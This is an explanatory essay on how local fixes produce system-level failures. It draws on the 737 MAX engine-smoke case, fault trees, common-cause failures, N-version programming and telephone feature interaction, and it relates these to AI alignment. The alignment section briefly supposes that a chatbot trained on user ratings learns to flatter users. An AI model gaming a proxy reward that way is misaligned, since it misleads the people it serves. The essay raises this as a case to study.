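# Local fixes that cause system-level failures: what safety-critical engineering shows and what carries over to AI alignment

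## What it means for a local fix to cause a system failure

Safety-critical engineering is the design of aircraft, spacecraft, cars, medical devices and other machines whose failure can kill people or destroy something very expensive. Engineers in these fields usually divide a machine into parts, give each part to a team, and improve or repair the parts one at a time. Sometimes a change to one part passes every test its team runs but makes the whole machine more dangerous. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, also divide their problem into parts, so they may be able to learn from engineers' experience. It is less clear how much of that experience applies, because nobody assembles a neural network from parts the way Boeing assembles an aircraft.

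### The load reduction device

The Boeing 737 MAX has two CFM International LEAP-1B engines, each with a large fan at the front. If a bird breaks a fan blade, the unbalanced fan keeps spinning, and its vibration can damage the engine, the wing and nearby structure. A mechanical link called the load reduction device guards against this. It gives way at a set load and separates the fan from its supports, so the worst of the vibration doesn't reach the rest of the aircraft. Pilots can't control the device. It also saves weight because, as FlightGlobal explained, the engine would otherwise need heavier parts to hold an unbalanced fan.

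The same separation lets oil leak from the sump and the supply tubes into the engine's main air path, according to EASA's *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator. The oil enters upstream of the ports where the aircraft draws off "bleed air", the compressed air used for ventilation. Hot engine parts turn the oil to smoke, and the ventilation system carries the smoke into the cabin and cockpit. The cockpit gets its air mainly from the left engine, while the cabin gets air from both engines.

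This happened twice in 2023, both times on Southwest Airlines flights. On 5 March a turkey vulture went into the right engine of an aircraft leaving Havana, and smoke filled the cabin. On 20 December a bald eagle went into the left engine of an aircraft leaving New Orleans with 139 people aboard. About 14 litres of oil entered the compressor, according to FlightGlobal, which drew on official and company documents. This time the smoke went to the cockpit, where the captain had trouble seeing the instruments. It cleared quickly once the first officer pulled the engine fire switch. Both aircraft landed safely, and the only injury was a minor one, to a passenger during the Havana evacuation. Accident investigators at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, later warned that smoke from a left engine could cut visibility in the cockpit to five inches within 30 seconds. NTSB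 (2026) concluded that if the New Orleans strike had happened at night or in cloud, "the consequences could be catastrophic".

CFM said the devices had "operated as designed", and the bleed-air system also followed its design. EASA explained that the system's valve closes automatically when the speed of the engine's core drops below a threshold, but a damaged engine may keep turning faster than that. The valve then stays open until the crew shuts down the engine or closes off its air. The rule for closing the valve did not refer to the load reduction device.

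In June 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, issued five recommendations. In the urgent one, from *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*, it asked the FAA to make sure pilots know about the smoke and Boeing's revised checklists. In two more, it asked Boeing and CFM to finish a software change that would prevent or limit the smoke, and in another it asked the American and European regulators to make that change compulsory. In the last, it asked those regulators and China's to find out whether the related LEAP-1A and LEAP-1C engines, on the Airbus A320neo and the Comac C919, carry the same risk.

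The software will detect that the device has activated and close the bleed valve automatically. In June 2025, Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* gave the software's expected date as the first quarter of 2026. The software was still in development when the US Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit in April 2026, with completion due that year and installation across the fleet by mid-2028, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. Broderick's undated article *Boeing and CFM Are Closing In On Leap Safety Fix* described CFM as close to finishing and the FAA as planning a mandate. Until the software is installed, the remedy depends on pilots remembering the right checklist.

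In October 2024 the FAA's own accident investigators urged a quicker fix, which was for crews to take off with the left engine's bleed air switched off to keep the smoke out of the cockpit. An FAA review board declined to require this because it judged that extra steps during take-off would add to pilots' workload and might create new hazards. The board was asking how the fix would affect everything else, which was also the question about the original device. It may still have struck the wrong balance, since the inspector general found that it had left some of the investigators' safety concerns unaddressed.

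### Some vocabulary

A *component* is any part that engineers design and test as a unit, such as a valve, an engine or a program. An *interface* is the agreed channel through which components affect one another, plus the assumptions each side's designers make about the other. The bleed ports are an interface, and the assumption is that air from them is fit to breathe. A *requirement* is a written statement of what a component or system must do, and a *specification* is a set of requirements.

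A *hazard* is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. Dense smoke in a cockpit is a hazard even if everybody lands safely.

Engineers distinguish a *fault*, which is a defect or abnormal condition in a component, from a *failure*, which occurs when a component or system stops doing what it must. A fault can lie in a program for years without causing a failure if the faulty line never runs. A *system-level failure* is a loss, or a breach of a safety constraint on the whole system, whether or not any single part broke. Fan blades broke on the two Southwest flights, but a broken blade does not by itself put smoke in a cockpit. The smoke came from the combination of the safeguard and the ventilation system, both of which were working correctly. Since a crew must be able to see and breathe, this was a system-level failure, though it turned out to be a mild one.

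The load reduction device is also a good example of a *component-wise fix*, meaning a repair, safeguard or improvement that engineers design for one part and judge by that part's own criterion. Engineers judged the device by the load that reaches the engine and airframe, and it succeeded by that measure.

A *regression* is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. The same aircraft provides a probable example. In September 2026, Boeing was returning 737 MAXs to older flight-management software because of a risk in the newest version, which airlines refused to use (Aviation Week, *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing*). The fault could make automated flight guidance disengage during an aborted landing (CBS News, *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*). The FAA cleared the issue in October because pilots remain in control when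 it occurs (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*).

Some harmful fixes never reach an airline. Boeing had promised to fix a safety problem in the 737 MAX's engine anti-ice system before delivering two new versions of the aircraft. The Air Current reported that Boeing's preferred solution created another safety issue and that the engineers had to start again after testing, which caused a delay.

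### Testing for an interaction

To call something a regression is to say when the trouble began. It leaves open whether the change was bad in itself or bad only in company. A simple subtraction separates the two. Measure how much change A alone alters some outcome, how much change B alone alters it, and how much both together alter it, always from the same starting point. Then

interaction = (effect of A and B together) − (effect of A alone) − (effect of B alone).

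Suppose the outcome is a safety score. Fix A alone raises it by 2, and fix B alone raises it by 1. If the fixes did not interact, both together would raise it by 3, but instead the score drops by 5. The interaction is −5 − 2 − 1 = −8. Each team can prove that its own fix is an improvement, even though the product is worse with both fixes than it was with neither.

Now suppose that A alone lowers the score by 2, B alone lowers it by 3, and both together lower it by 5. A test of only the finished product would show the same drop of 5 as in the first case, but the interaction is now −5 + 2 + 3 = 0. The two changes are harmful separately and happened to coincide, so each team could have caught its own by testing it alone. Better component testing would therefore prevent this failure, but it wouldn't help with the first.

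The LEAP-1B case counts as a real interaction because smoke enters the cockpit only when the device activates while the left engine's bleed air is on. The investigators therefore proposed taking off with that bleed air off, which would keep the cockpit clear even if the device activated.

Whether A and B interact depends on how the failure rate is measured. If a system fails 1 time in 100, and A and B each double that rate, together they raise it to 4 in 100. In percentage points, each alone adds 1 and both together add 3, so the interaction is +1. Measured in doublings, there is no interaction, because two doublings account for the whole increase. An analyst should therefore choose the scale before looking at the result. For safety, the natural choice is usually the number of extra failures, because those are what harm people.

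The test also requires four measurements (neither change, A alone, B alone, and both), and their errors accumulate. If each measurement has an independent standard error of *s*, a single change's effect has a standard error of about 1.4*s* and the interaction has one of 2*s*. Estimating the interaction as precisely as a single effect therefore takes twice as much data per measurement, for each pair of changes tested.

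### Three routes from a local fix to a system failure

One way a local fix can cause a system failure is through a missing requirement at an interface. Each side meets its specification, but neither specification covers what one side does to the other. The LEAP-1B fits this description well, since the new software in effect adds the requirement "when the load reduction device activates, close the bleed valve". A missing requirement at an interface was also the probable cause of the loss of the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander in 1999.

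A system can also fail when two functions share one actuator (a part that moves something) or one resource. Suppose a burglar alarm locks a door when it detects an intruder, a fire alarm unlocks the same door when it detects smoke, and each passes its own test. If an intruder starts a fire, whether the door locks depends on which alarm has priority, which neither installer had any reason to set. Before the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software and pilots were moving the same tail surface in opposite directions.

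The remaining route is a fix that removes whatever was masking another fault. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads 3 degrees too high and its controller, because of an old programming mistake, subtracts 3 degrees from every reading. The room is at the right temperature, so nobody complains. A technician then replaces the sensor with an accurate one. The new sensor passes its test, but the room is now 3 degrees too warm. Correcting only the controller would have made it 3 degrees too cold. Correcting both keeps the room at the right temperature and makes the system understandable. If each degree of error counts as −1, the interaction between the two fixes is 0 + 3 + 3 = +6. Interactions can therefore be benign, and a correct repair can look like a mistake when it is made alone.

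The routes call for different precautions. Reviewers can look for a missing requirement by reading two specifications side by side, and they can find most sharing by listing everything that commands a given actuator. Hidden faults are harder to find because the system's good behaviour conceals them.

### Alignment and trained networks

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Researchers divide it into *alignment subproblems*. Some researchers study how to specify the objective. For example, a company that trains a chatbot to earn high ratings from users may get one that flatters them, because ratings are only a proxy for helpfulness. Others study whether a system that behaved well in training will still behave well in situations unlike its training. Others work on supervising systems whose output is too long or too expert for people to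 check, on making models resist users who try to talk them out of their safeguards, and on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside the network. Each subproblem has its own methods and measures of success, so work on each can produce a component-wise fix.

In AI alignment, the system being repaired is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers called *weights*. A large model has many billions of them. Training starts with roughly random weights. A program runs the network on some examples, measures how far the output is from what the developers wanted, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves all the weights a small step. In symbols, each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇L(*w*), where L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The program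 repeats this a very large number of times. No engineer specifies what a particular weight is for, as they would for a part of an engine.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained network on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of declining dangerous requests. It uses the same steps as the original training, but it starts from weights that already support everything else the model can do, and it may change any of them. Fine-tuning is one kind of *intervention*, meaning any deliberate change to a trained model. Other interventions include editing a single fact, removing a body of knowledge, and compressing the model to run with less computing power.

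The subtraction test works on interventions in a model as it does on aircraft parts. It is easier in one respect, because a developer can copy a model four times, while nobody can arrange four identical bird strikes. But the developer has no parts list. An investigator who finds smoke in a cockpit can trace the air back to a port and a valve, and can ask who wrote the requirement for that valve. A developer has no similar components and documents for tracing an unwanted interaction between two rounds of fine-tuning.

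### Four views

People who study accidents disagree about how far hazards can be separated, and they would draw different lessons from the LEAP-1B. Those who hold the *decomposition view* think that engineers can allocate hazards to parts and solve them there, given good interfaces, so they would see the new valve software as completing an unfinished interface. Those who hold the *interaction-management view* think that teams can build parts separately if someone afterwards detects and resolves the interactions. They would say the failure was that two bird strikes revealed this interaction before engineers found it. Supporters of the *system-theoretic view* think that safety is a property of the whole system and that control has to maintain it, so they would consider the pilots' training and the FAA's review board as much a part of the case as the valve. Supporters of the *normal-accident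 view* are the most pessimistic. They think that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly and with little slack will have accidents that further safeguards cannot prevent, and they could point out that the load reduction device was itself a safeguard.

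## The case for dividing hazards among components

An airliner has too many parts for anyone to understand them all together, so proponents of the decomposition view divide the safety work among its systems. They start with the losses that the whole aircraft must avoid, work out what each system must do to avoid them, and give each system a written requirement and a share of the permitted risk. A team that meets its requirement has then done its part to keep the whole aircraft safe. Proponents do not claim that reliable parts are enough to make an aircraft safe.

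Aircraft certification is a highly developed version of this approach. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe. The FAA also expects checks on the aircraft as a whole, which qualifies the approach and probably strengthens it.

### Sharing out the risk

The work begins with a *functional hazard assessment*. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems must do, such as slowing the aircraft on the runway. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong, given the phase of flight, the weather and how the crew would cope. Each bad outcome is a *failure condition*, and its severity determines how rare it must be.

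| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

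The last figure, one in a billion, goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

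10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

One in a billion per flight hour is therefore the limit for a single failure condition. An aircraft with 100 such conditions, all at the limit, would suffer a catastrophic failure once in 10 million flight hours on average. The regulators assumed the number 100 rather than counting. If an aircraft had 500 such conditions, the same rule would allow five times the total risk. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record, but it warns that the figure is not a goal for accident rates. It also doesn't accept a design in which one failure can destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is.

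### Fault trees and failure mode analysis

The designer of a valve can't do much with a target for the whole braking function until someone works out how the valve contributes. The usual tool for this is a *fault tree*, which Bell Telephone Laboratories first used in 1962 on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile (Rausand, 2005). An analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and identifies its immediate, necessary and sufficient causes. The analyst joins the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, or with an AND gate if all of them must occur together. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at events simple enough to have failure data. Finally, the analyst finds the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of these basic events that produce the event at the top.

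Teaching slides from the University of Nottingham give an example. A system has three sensors, and at least two must detect a hazard before it shuts down. The system fails if any two sensors fail, so the minimal cut sets are sensors 1 and 2, sensors 2 and 3, and sensors 1 and 3. Suppose each sensor fails independently with probability 10⁻⁴. Each pair then fails with probability 10⁻⁸, and the system fails with probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Engineers can also start with a limit for the system and calculate the limit for each sensor. If the system may fail only once in a billion demands, then 3*p*² = 10⁻⁹, so each sensor may fail about once in 55,000 demands. The sensor's supplier can work to that limit without seeing the rest of the fault tree.

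Meeting the target for total probability is not always enough. One example from the FAA pairs an ordinary failure with a hidden one. The ordinary failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a flight of two and a half hours. The hidden failure can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already present is as high as 4 × 10⁻³. The probability of both is 10⁻⁹ per flight, but the design is still unacceptable because the FAA limits the probability of the hidden failure to 1 × 10⁻³. While the hidden failure is present, the aircraft is, without anyone knowing, a single failure away from catastrophe.

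*Failure mode and effects analysis* works in the opposite direction, from the parts upwards. An engineer lists the ways each component can fail, estimates how often each occurs, and traces its effect on the system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) applies the method to two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³. Ninety per cent of failures leave an amplifier "open", and the system keeps running on the other one. Five per cent are short circuits, which bring down the whole system. The last five per cent cover 28 other modes, which the analyst cautiously treats as equally bad. Each amplifier therefore contributes 10⁻⁴ to the probability of system failure, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The total would be ten times higher if the analyst assumed that any amplifier failure would bring down the system.

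This method covers one failure at a time, so the amplifier table leaves out the case in which both amplifiers fail open. The omission hardly matters here, because that case has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁷. But in a system already well protected against single failures, combinations may be most of the remaining risk. Engineers therefore use both methods and compare them. An advisory board reviewing the redesigned flight-control software of the 737 MAX asked Boeing to confirm that the bottom-up analysis covered combined failures of the trim system and the spoilers, the panels on the wing that reduce lift, and accepted Boeing's answer (FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020)). The board also had Boeing explain an error in one of the fault trees, so fault trees evidently need checking even when experienced people build them.

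### When one cause defeats two safeguards

All this multiplication depends on failures being independent. Take two channels, either of which can do the job alone, and suppose that each fails with probability 10⁻⁴. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables the other channel too, such as a shared power supply or the same mistake by the same mechanic. This is a *common-cause failure*. The probability of losing both becomes

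(0.9 × 10⁻⁴)² + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is about a thousand times worse. The second term accounts for nearly all of it, so a third channel exposed to the same cause would barely help. To keep shared failures from adding more than independent ones do, the engineers would have to get the shared fraction down to one failure in 10,000. NASA works a similar case with three components that each fail once in a thousand. If just 1% of failures are shared, the probability of losing all three rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Engineers call the shared fraction *β*, and they estimate it from records of past failures.

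Defenders of decomposition have long known about this problem. The FAA rightly counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer shows that they are independent. It describes three ways to look for hidden connections. One is to go through the aircraft zone by zone and ask what a leak or breakage could do to neighbouring equipment. Another is to trace the effects of outside events, such as fires and bird strikes, through every system they touch. The third is to look for shared mistakes in specification, design, manufacture and maintenance. The FAA's examples of common causes include protective devices that disconnect several systems at once when they overheat, so its procedure covers safeguards that themselves cause failures.

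### Programs that fail together

A spare metal part is useful because parts wear out at somewhat different times, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and will fail on the same input. To address this, researchers in the late 1970s proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. This works as well as a spare part only if the teams make different mistakes. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) pointed out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that design faults, unlike physical wear, cannot be assumed to be independent.

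*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, reports the best-known test. Leveson later became a prominent critic of treating safety as a matter of reliable parts. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

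Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180.

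Voting would still have helped a lot. Suppose someone picks three of the 27 programs at random and counts a case as lost whenever at least two of them are wrong. Based on the published counts, an average trio would lose about 37 cases per million, compared with about 700 for an average single program. That makes three versions roughly 19 times as reliable as one. If the programs had failed independently, the trio would have lost only about one case per million, an improvement of more than 600 times.

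Knight and Leveson addressed several objections in their paper. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the one with the most experience of this kind of software also shared several faults with others. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and the researchers agreed that their result applied only to small pieces of a large system. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless, or that the same thing would happen with every problem. After publication, some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had described it inaccurately. One experiment on one problem can't establish the shared fraction for all software, but it does show that engineers can't assume independence just because teams work apart.

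Engineers can measure the dependence and allow for it in moderately reliable programs, as this experiment did. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft need. The arithmetic supports this, since a billion hours of testing would take one computer about 114,000 years. The question is topical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observed. It also matters for AI safety techniques, whose failures may be correlated.

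### Guarantees in place of probabilities

Computer scientists have a way of dividing a problem that needs no failure rates. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each component comes with a promise of the form "if my surroundings behave like this, I will behave like that". The simplest rule for combining two such promises is:

- If M1 guarantees G under assumption A,
- and M2 guarantees P under assumption G,
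- then M1 and M2 together guarantee P under A.

Suppose a train must brake whenever its speed exceeds 100 km/h (P). M1 is a speedometer that measures how fast the wheels turn. If the wheels do not slip (A), its reading is within 2 km/h of the true speed (G). M2 is a controller that applies the brakes whenever the reading is above 98 km/h. If G holds, M2 ensures P, because the reading must be above 98 whenever the true speed is above 100. By the rule, the two components together satisfy P as long as the wheels do not slip.

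Dividing the hazard this way helps when engineers change a part. If they fit a new speedometer, they only need to check that it is also accurate to within 2 km/h, and they can leave the controller alone. If the new one is accurate only to within 3 km/h, the proof no longer holds. The speedometer might show 97.5 km/h when the train is doing 100.5, and the brakes would stay off. The team can find this out without running a train.

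The rule is non-circular because the speedometer's guarantee does not depend on the controller's. Circular guarantees are riskier. For example, if two people each promise to pay only after the other pays, both could keep their promises without either ever paying. Computer scientists have sound rules for some circular cases. These typically require showing that each guarantee holds at one moment if the other held at every earlier moment.

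The rule gives no protection once an assumption fails. On the 737 MAX, any guarantee of clean cockpit air rested on the assumption that the engine supplied clean air, so the guarantee no longer held when the load reduction device activated.

### The evidence in its favour

Airlines have a very good safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by NASA and regulators from ten authorities, reported about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. American airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. The American figure became much worse in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

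It is hard to say how much of aviation's safety record is due to dividing up hazards, because pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation improved over the same decades, and no comparable industry built airliners another way. The panel was also writing in response to two 737 MAX crashes. Still, the record shows that dividing up hazards is compatible with a very high level of safety, and critics of the method have to explain why it has done so well.

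The reuse of proven parts also supports dividing hazards among components. If a system closely resembles one already in service, the FAA may accept the earlier system's service history in place of some new analysis. Safety evidence from one aircraft can therefore apply to another, which would make little sense if safety were a property only of the whole aircraft. But the manufacturer must identify the differences and explain why the old record still applies. For the most serious failure conditions in complex systems, it must establish close similarity in both the design and its use, including how the system is installed, because a part's record depends partly on where it was used.

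The strongest argument for dividing hazards among components may be the number of states a system can have. A system of 100 parts, each either working or failed, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. If the parts are divided into ten groups of ten that affect one another only through simple interfaces, each group has 1,024 states, for a total of 10,240 when the groups are examined separately. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for integrated systems. Critics who want engineers to consider the whole aircraft must also leave most of its states unexamined, and they should explain which ones.

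### What the argument needs

The saving in that last calculation depends on the ten groups being separate, which is the most important condition in practice. Parts must influence one another only through interfaces that engineers have declared. The FAA allows manufacturers to assess systems largely one at a time when the interfaces are "relatively few and simple, and hence readily understandable". For more complex systems, it recommends starting from the whole aircraft. Heat, vibration, leaking fluid and a tired crew can all connect systems that the drawings show as separate.

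The requirements must also be complete. A proof that the brakes come on above 100 km/h does not establish what happens if they come on in a tunnel during a fire. Fault trees have the same limit because, as NASA notes, each one covers only the causes its analyst considered realistic. Engineers must also consider minor failure conditions, because several of them together can be catastrophic.

Finally, engineers must know how far failures depend on one another, even though the failures need not be independent. Suppose a system's two channels may fail together at most once in a billion hours. If their failures are independent, each channel can fail about once in 32,000 hours. If a tenth of each channel's failures also disable the other, each can fail only about once in 100 million hours. A team that does not know how many failures are shared cannot tell its suppliers what failure rate to meet.

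## Feature interaction in telephones and cars, and the case for managing it

Dividing a system into groups saves work only if the groups are separate, and the parts of a telephone service could not be kept separate. In telephony, a *feature* is an addition to the basic service, such as call waiting or voice mail. Different teams built features at different times and tested each one alone with the basic service. But every feature changes what happens to a call, and one call may pass through several. Engineers call it a *feature interaction* when features that work alone change or defeat one another in combination. People who hold the interaction-management view expect these interactions and rely on someone to find and resolve them afterwards.

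### How telephone features multiplied

Telephone features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control switches, according to Zave (1999), *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*. Pamela Zave, who worked on feature interaction at AT&T, says in her reading list, *About Feature Interaction*, that it was recognized as an important problem in the early 1980s. Commercial pressure then made it worse. According to Reiff-Marganiec (2002), *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, customers came to expect more features, and operators wanted to sell more of them because basic calls were becoming less profitable. Researchers started a regular series of workshops on feature interaction in 1992.

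At first, experienced designers handled interactions by hand. There were few features, and the company that built the switch usually wrote them too, so a designer who saw a clash could edit the code. This stopped working as features multiplied and the switching software grew old, fragile and badly documented. Deregulation then let rival companies put features on the same network. A designer can't edit a competitor's code, and may not know the competitor's feature exists until a call reaches it.

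Zave listed some common reasons why features interfere. Two features may respond to the same event, or the people at either end of a call may use their features to pursue conflicting goals. A signal may also have two meanings. For example, a traveller calls her voice mail, paying by credit card, and presses the # key because the voice-mail system requires it. The credit-card feature treats # as an instruction to end the call and start another.

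### Two calls that go wrong

*Feature interaction*, a review of the field by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), gives two examples. In the first, one subscriber, Alice, has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. Call waiting plays a tone during a call to tell her that somebody else is trying to reach her. Call forwarding sends callers to another number, say her assistant's, while her line is in use. If Carol rings while Alice is talking to Bob, both features are due to act. If the network forwards Carol's call, Alice never hears the tone. If it plays the tone and keeps Carol waiting, the assistant's phone doesn't ring.

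A company could play the tone first and forward the call if Alice ignores it for 15 seconds. Alice might well prefer that. But neither feature's designer wrote that rule, and somebody has to notice the conflict before anyone can write it.

In the other example, Alice's line has originating call screening, which blocks calls to numbers on a list, and Carol's number is on it. Bob forwards his calls to Carol when his line is busy. When Alice dials Bob, the screening feature lets the call through because Bob's number isn't on the list. Bob's line is busy, so his forwarding feature sends the call to Carol, who answers. Alice has reached a number that her line should block. If the network had stopped the call at the forwarding step, Bob's feature would have failed instead.

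This interaction is harder to find because nobody subscribes to both features. An engineer who checked Alice's subscriptions would find call screening but no feature that conflicts with it. The two features also act at different stages of the call and possibly in different parts of the network.

In a version that Zave described, Carol has blocked Alice. Bob is responsible for the forwarded leg of Alice's call, so his forwarding feature relabels the call with his number, and it gets past Carol's block. If Carol misses the call and has her phone return it, the phone calls Bob's number, which forwards the call back to Carol.

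### Defining an interaction

Researchers make the idea precise with *properties*, which are exact statements of how a feature must behave. Write F ⊨ p for "feature F satisfies property p", and F1 ⊕ F2 for the service with both features running. The two features interact if

F1 ⊨ p1 and F2 ⊨ p2, but F1 ⊕ F2 does not satisfy both p1 and p2.

In the first example, p1 could be "a caller who rings during another call waits while the subscriber hears a tone", and p2 could be "a caller who rings during another call goes to the forwarding number". Carol can't both wait on Alice's line and go to the assistant, so the combination must violate p1 or p2. Unlike the subtraction test for interactions, this definition gives only a yes or a no, not a measure of how much harm the combination does.

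The formal definition therefore also covers interactions that designers want. Zave complained that most of the literature treats every interaction as bad, and offered the handling of busy lines as a counterexample. A company may have several features for a busy line: forwarding the call, interrupting the subscriber, trying again later and offering voice mail. Suppose each has a priority, and the network applies only the highest-priority feature that is switched on. A lower-priority feature then doesn't behave as described, so by the formal definition the two interact, as the designers intended. Without the priority rule, designers who added a second feature would have to change the first one's condition from "the line is busy" to "the line is busy and the second feature is off".

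Software sometimes can't determine whether a feature interaction is desirable, because that depends on why people are using the features. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob, her secretary, is at Carol's desk, a call for Alice should go through to Carol's phone. If Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary, and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should stop at Bob's phone, where Alice can answer it. The features and their settings are the same in both cases.

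### The number of combinations

A system with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. For 50 features, that is 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. An engineer who checked one combination an hour, 40 hours a week, would need about seven months for the pairs and more than nine years for the triples. A 51st feature would add 50 pairs and 1,225 triples. Each combination also contains many cases, because the features can start in different orders and belong to different people.

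Most feature combinations are harmless, so companies can save effort by screening them first. Calder and colleagues found that many researchers favoured this *filtering*, in which a quick check discards combinations unlikely to cause problems and leaves the rest for laborious analysis. *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* proposes a mechanical check that marks every spot that could be critical, including some harmless ones, for people to examine. The effort saved depends on how many false alarms the check raises.

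### Avoidance, detection and resolution

Engineers can respond to interactions by designing the system so that some kinds never arise (avoidance), looking for the ones that do (detection), or making rules for what should happen when features conflict (resolution). Most real schemes combine these approaches.

Zave and Michael Jackson's *distributed feature composition*, or DFC, relies mainly on avoidance. Each feature is a separate box, and the network routes a call through a chain of boxes, first the caller's features and then those of the person called. A box communicates only with its neighbours in the chain and passes signals along unchanged when it has nothing to do. It doesn't need to know which other features are present. Designers control how features interact by choosing the order of the boxes.

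One of the failures on Zave's list shows why the order of the feature boxes matters. Bob has voice mail and has blocked calls from Alice. The blocking feature plays a ringing tone to the unwanted caller without ringing any phone. If Alice's call reaches the voice-mail box first, that box passes the call along and waits for an answer. The blocking box stops the call, so no answer comes, and voice mail prompts Alice to leave a message. If the blocking box comes first, Alice hears only the ringing tone, because her call never reaches voice mail. The designers can correct the fault by swapping the two boxes, without changing the code in either.

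One ordered list is much easier to maintain than 1,225 agreements between pairs of features, though whoever chooses the order must still work out which pairs it affects. The papers in *About Feature Interaction* include proofs about how DFC routes calls and a report on an internet telephone service that used DFC to manage interactions. They also include a study of features that send commands as sounds on the voice channel, where the proposed method removes only some of the unwanted interactions. Much of this evidence comes from DFC's designers, so it supports the claim that the method can work more than the claim that other companies would find it practical.

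Many researchers turned to *model checking* to detect feature interactions. An engineer describes each feature as a set of states and the steps between them, and writes the required properties in formal logic. A program called a model checker then explores every state that the combined features can reach. If it finds one that violates a property, it prints the steps that lead to it. The number of states is again a problem, because it multiplies with every feature added. Calder and colleagues listed ten projects that compared formal models of features with formal properties, and credited only one with full model checking. The others examined only part of the behaviour or used weaker methods. The results also apply only to the model, which may differ from the software in the network.

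Researchers needed known cases on which to test such methods. Bellcore, a laboratory shared by the regional American telephone companies, compiled a benchmark of interactions and sorted them by cause and by how many users and parts of the network were involved. A benchmark can show that a method finds known interactions, but companies mainly need to find unknown ones. Calder and colleagues criticized the field as a whole for testing mostly on known interactions, though they mentioned two public contests in which competing methods found unexpected ones.

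Engineers can't check at design time for conflicts with a competitor's secret feature, so some researchers put a program called a *feature manager* in the network to watch calls as they happen. Dave Marples and Evan Magill's version needs no advance description of the features. It registers an interaction whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. It then tries out the possible responses, undoes them, and commits to one using an order of precedence. In a scheme from other researchers, each feature has an agent that rates how desirable an outcome is from 0 to 100, and the highest rating wins. Many systems simply ended the call when features conflicted. Calder and colleagues thought this defensible, because losing a call does very little harm and a cleverer rule might confuse the customer.

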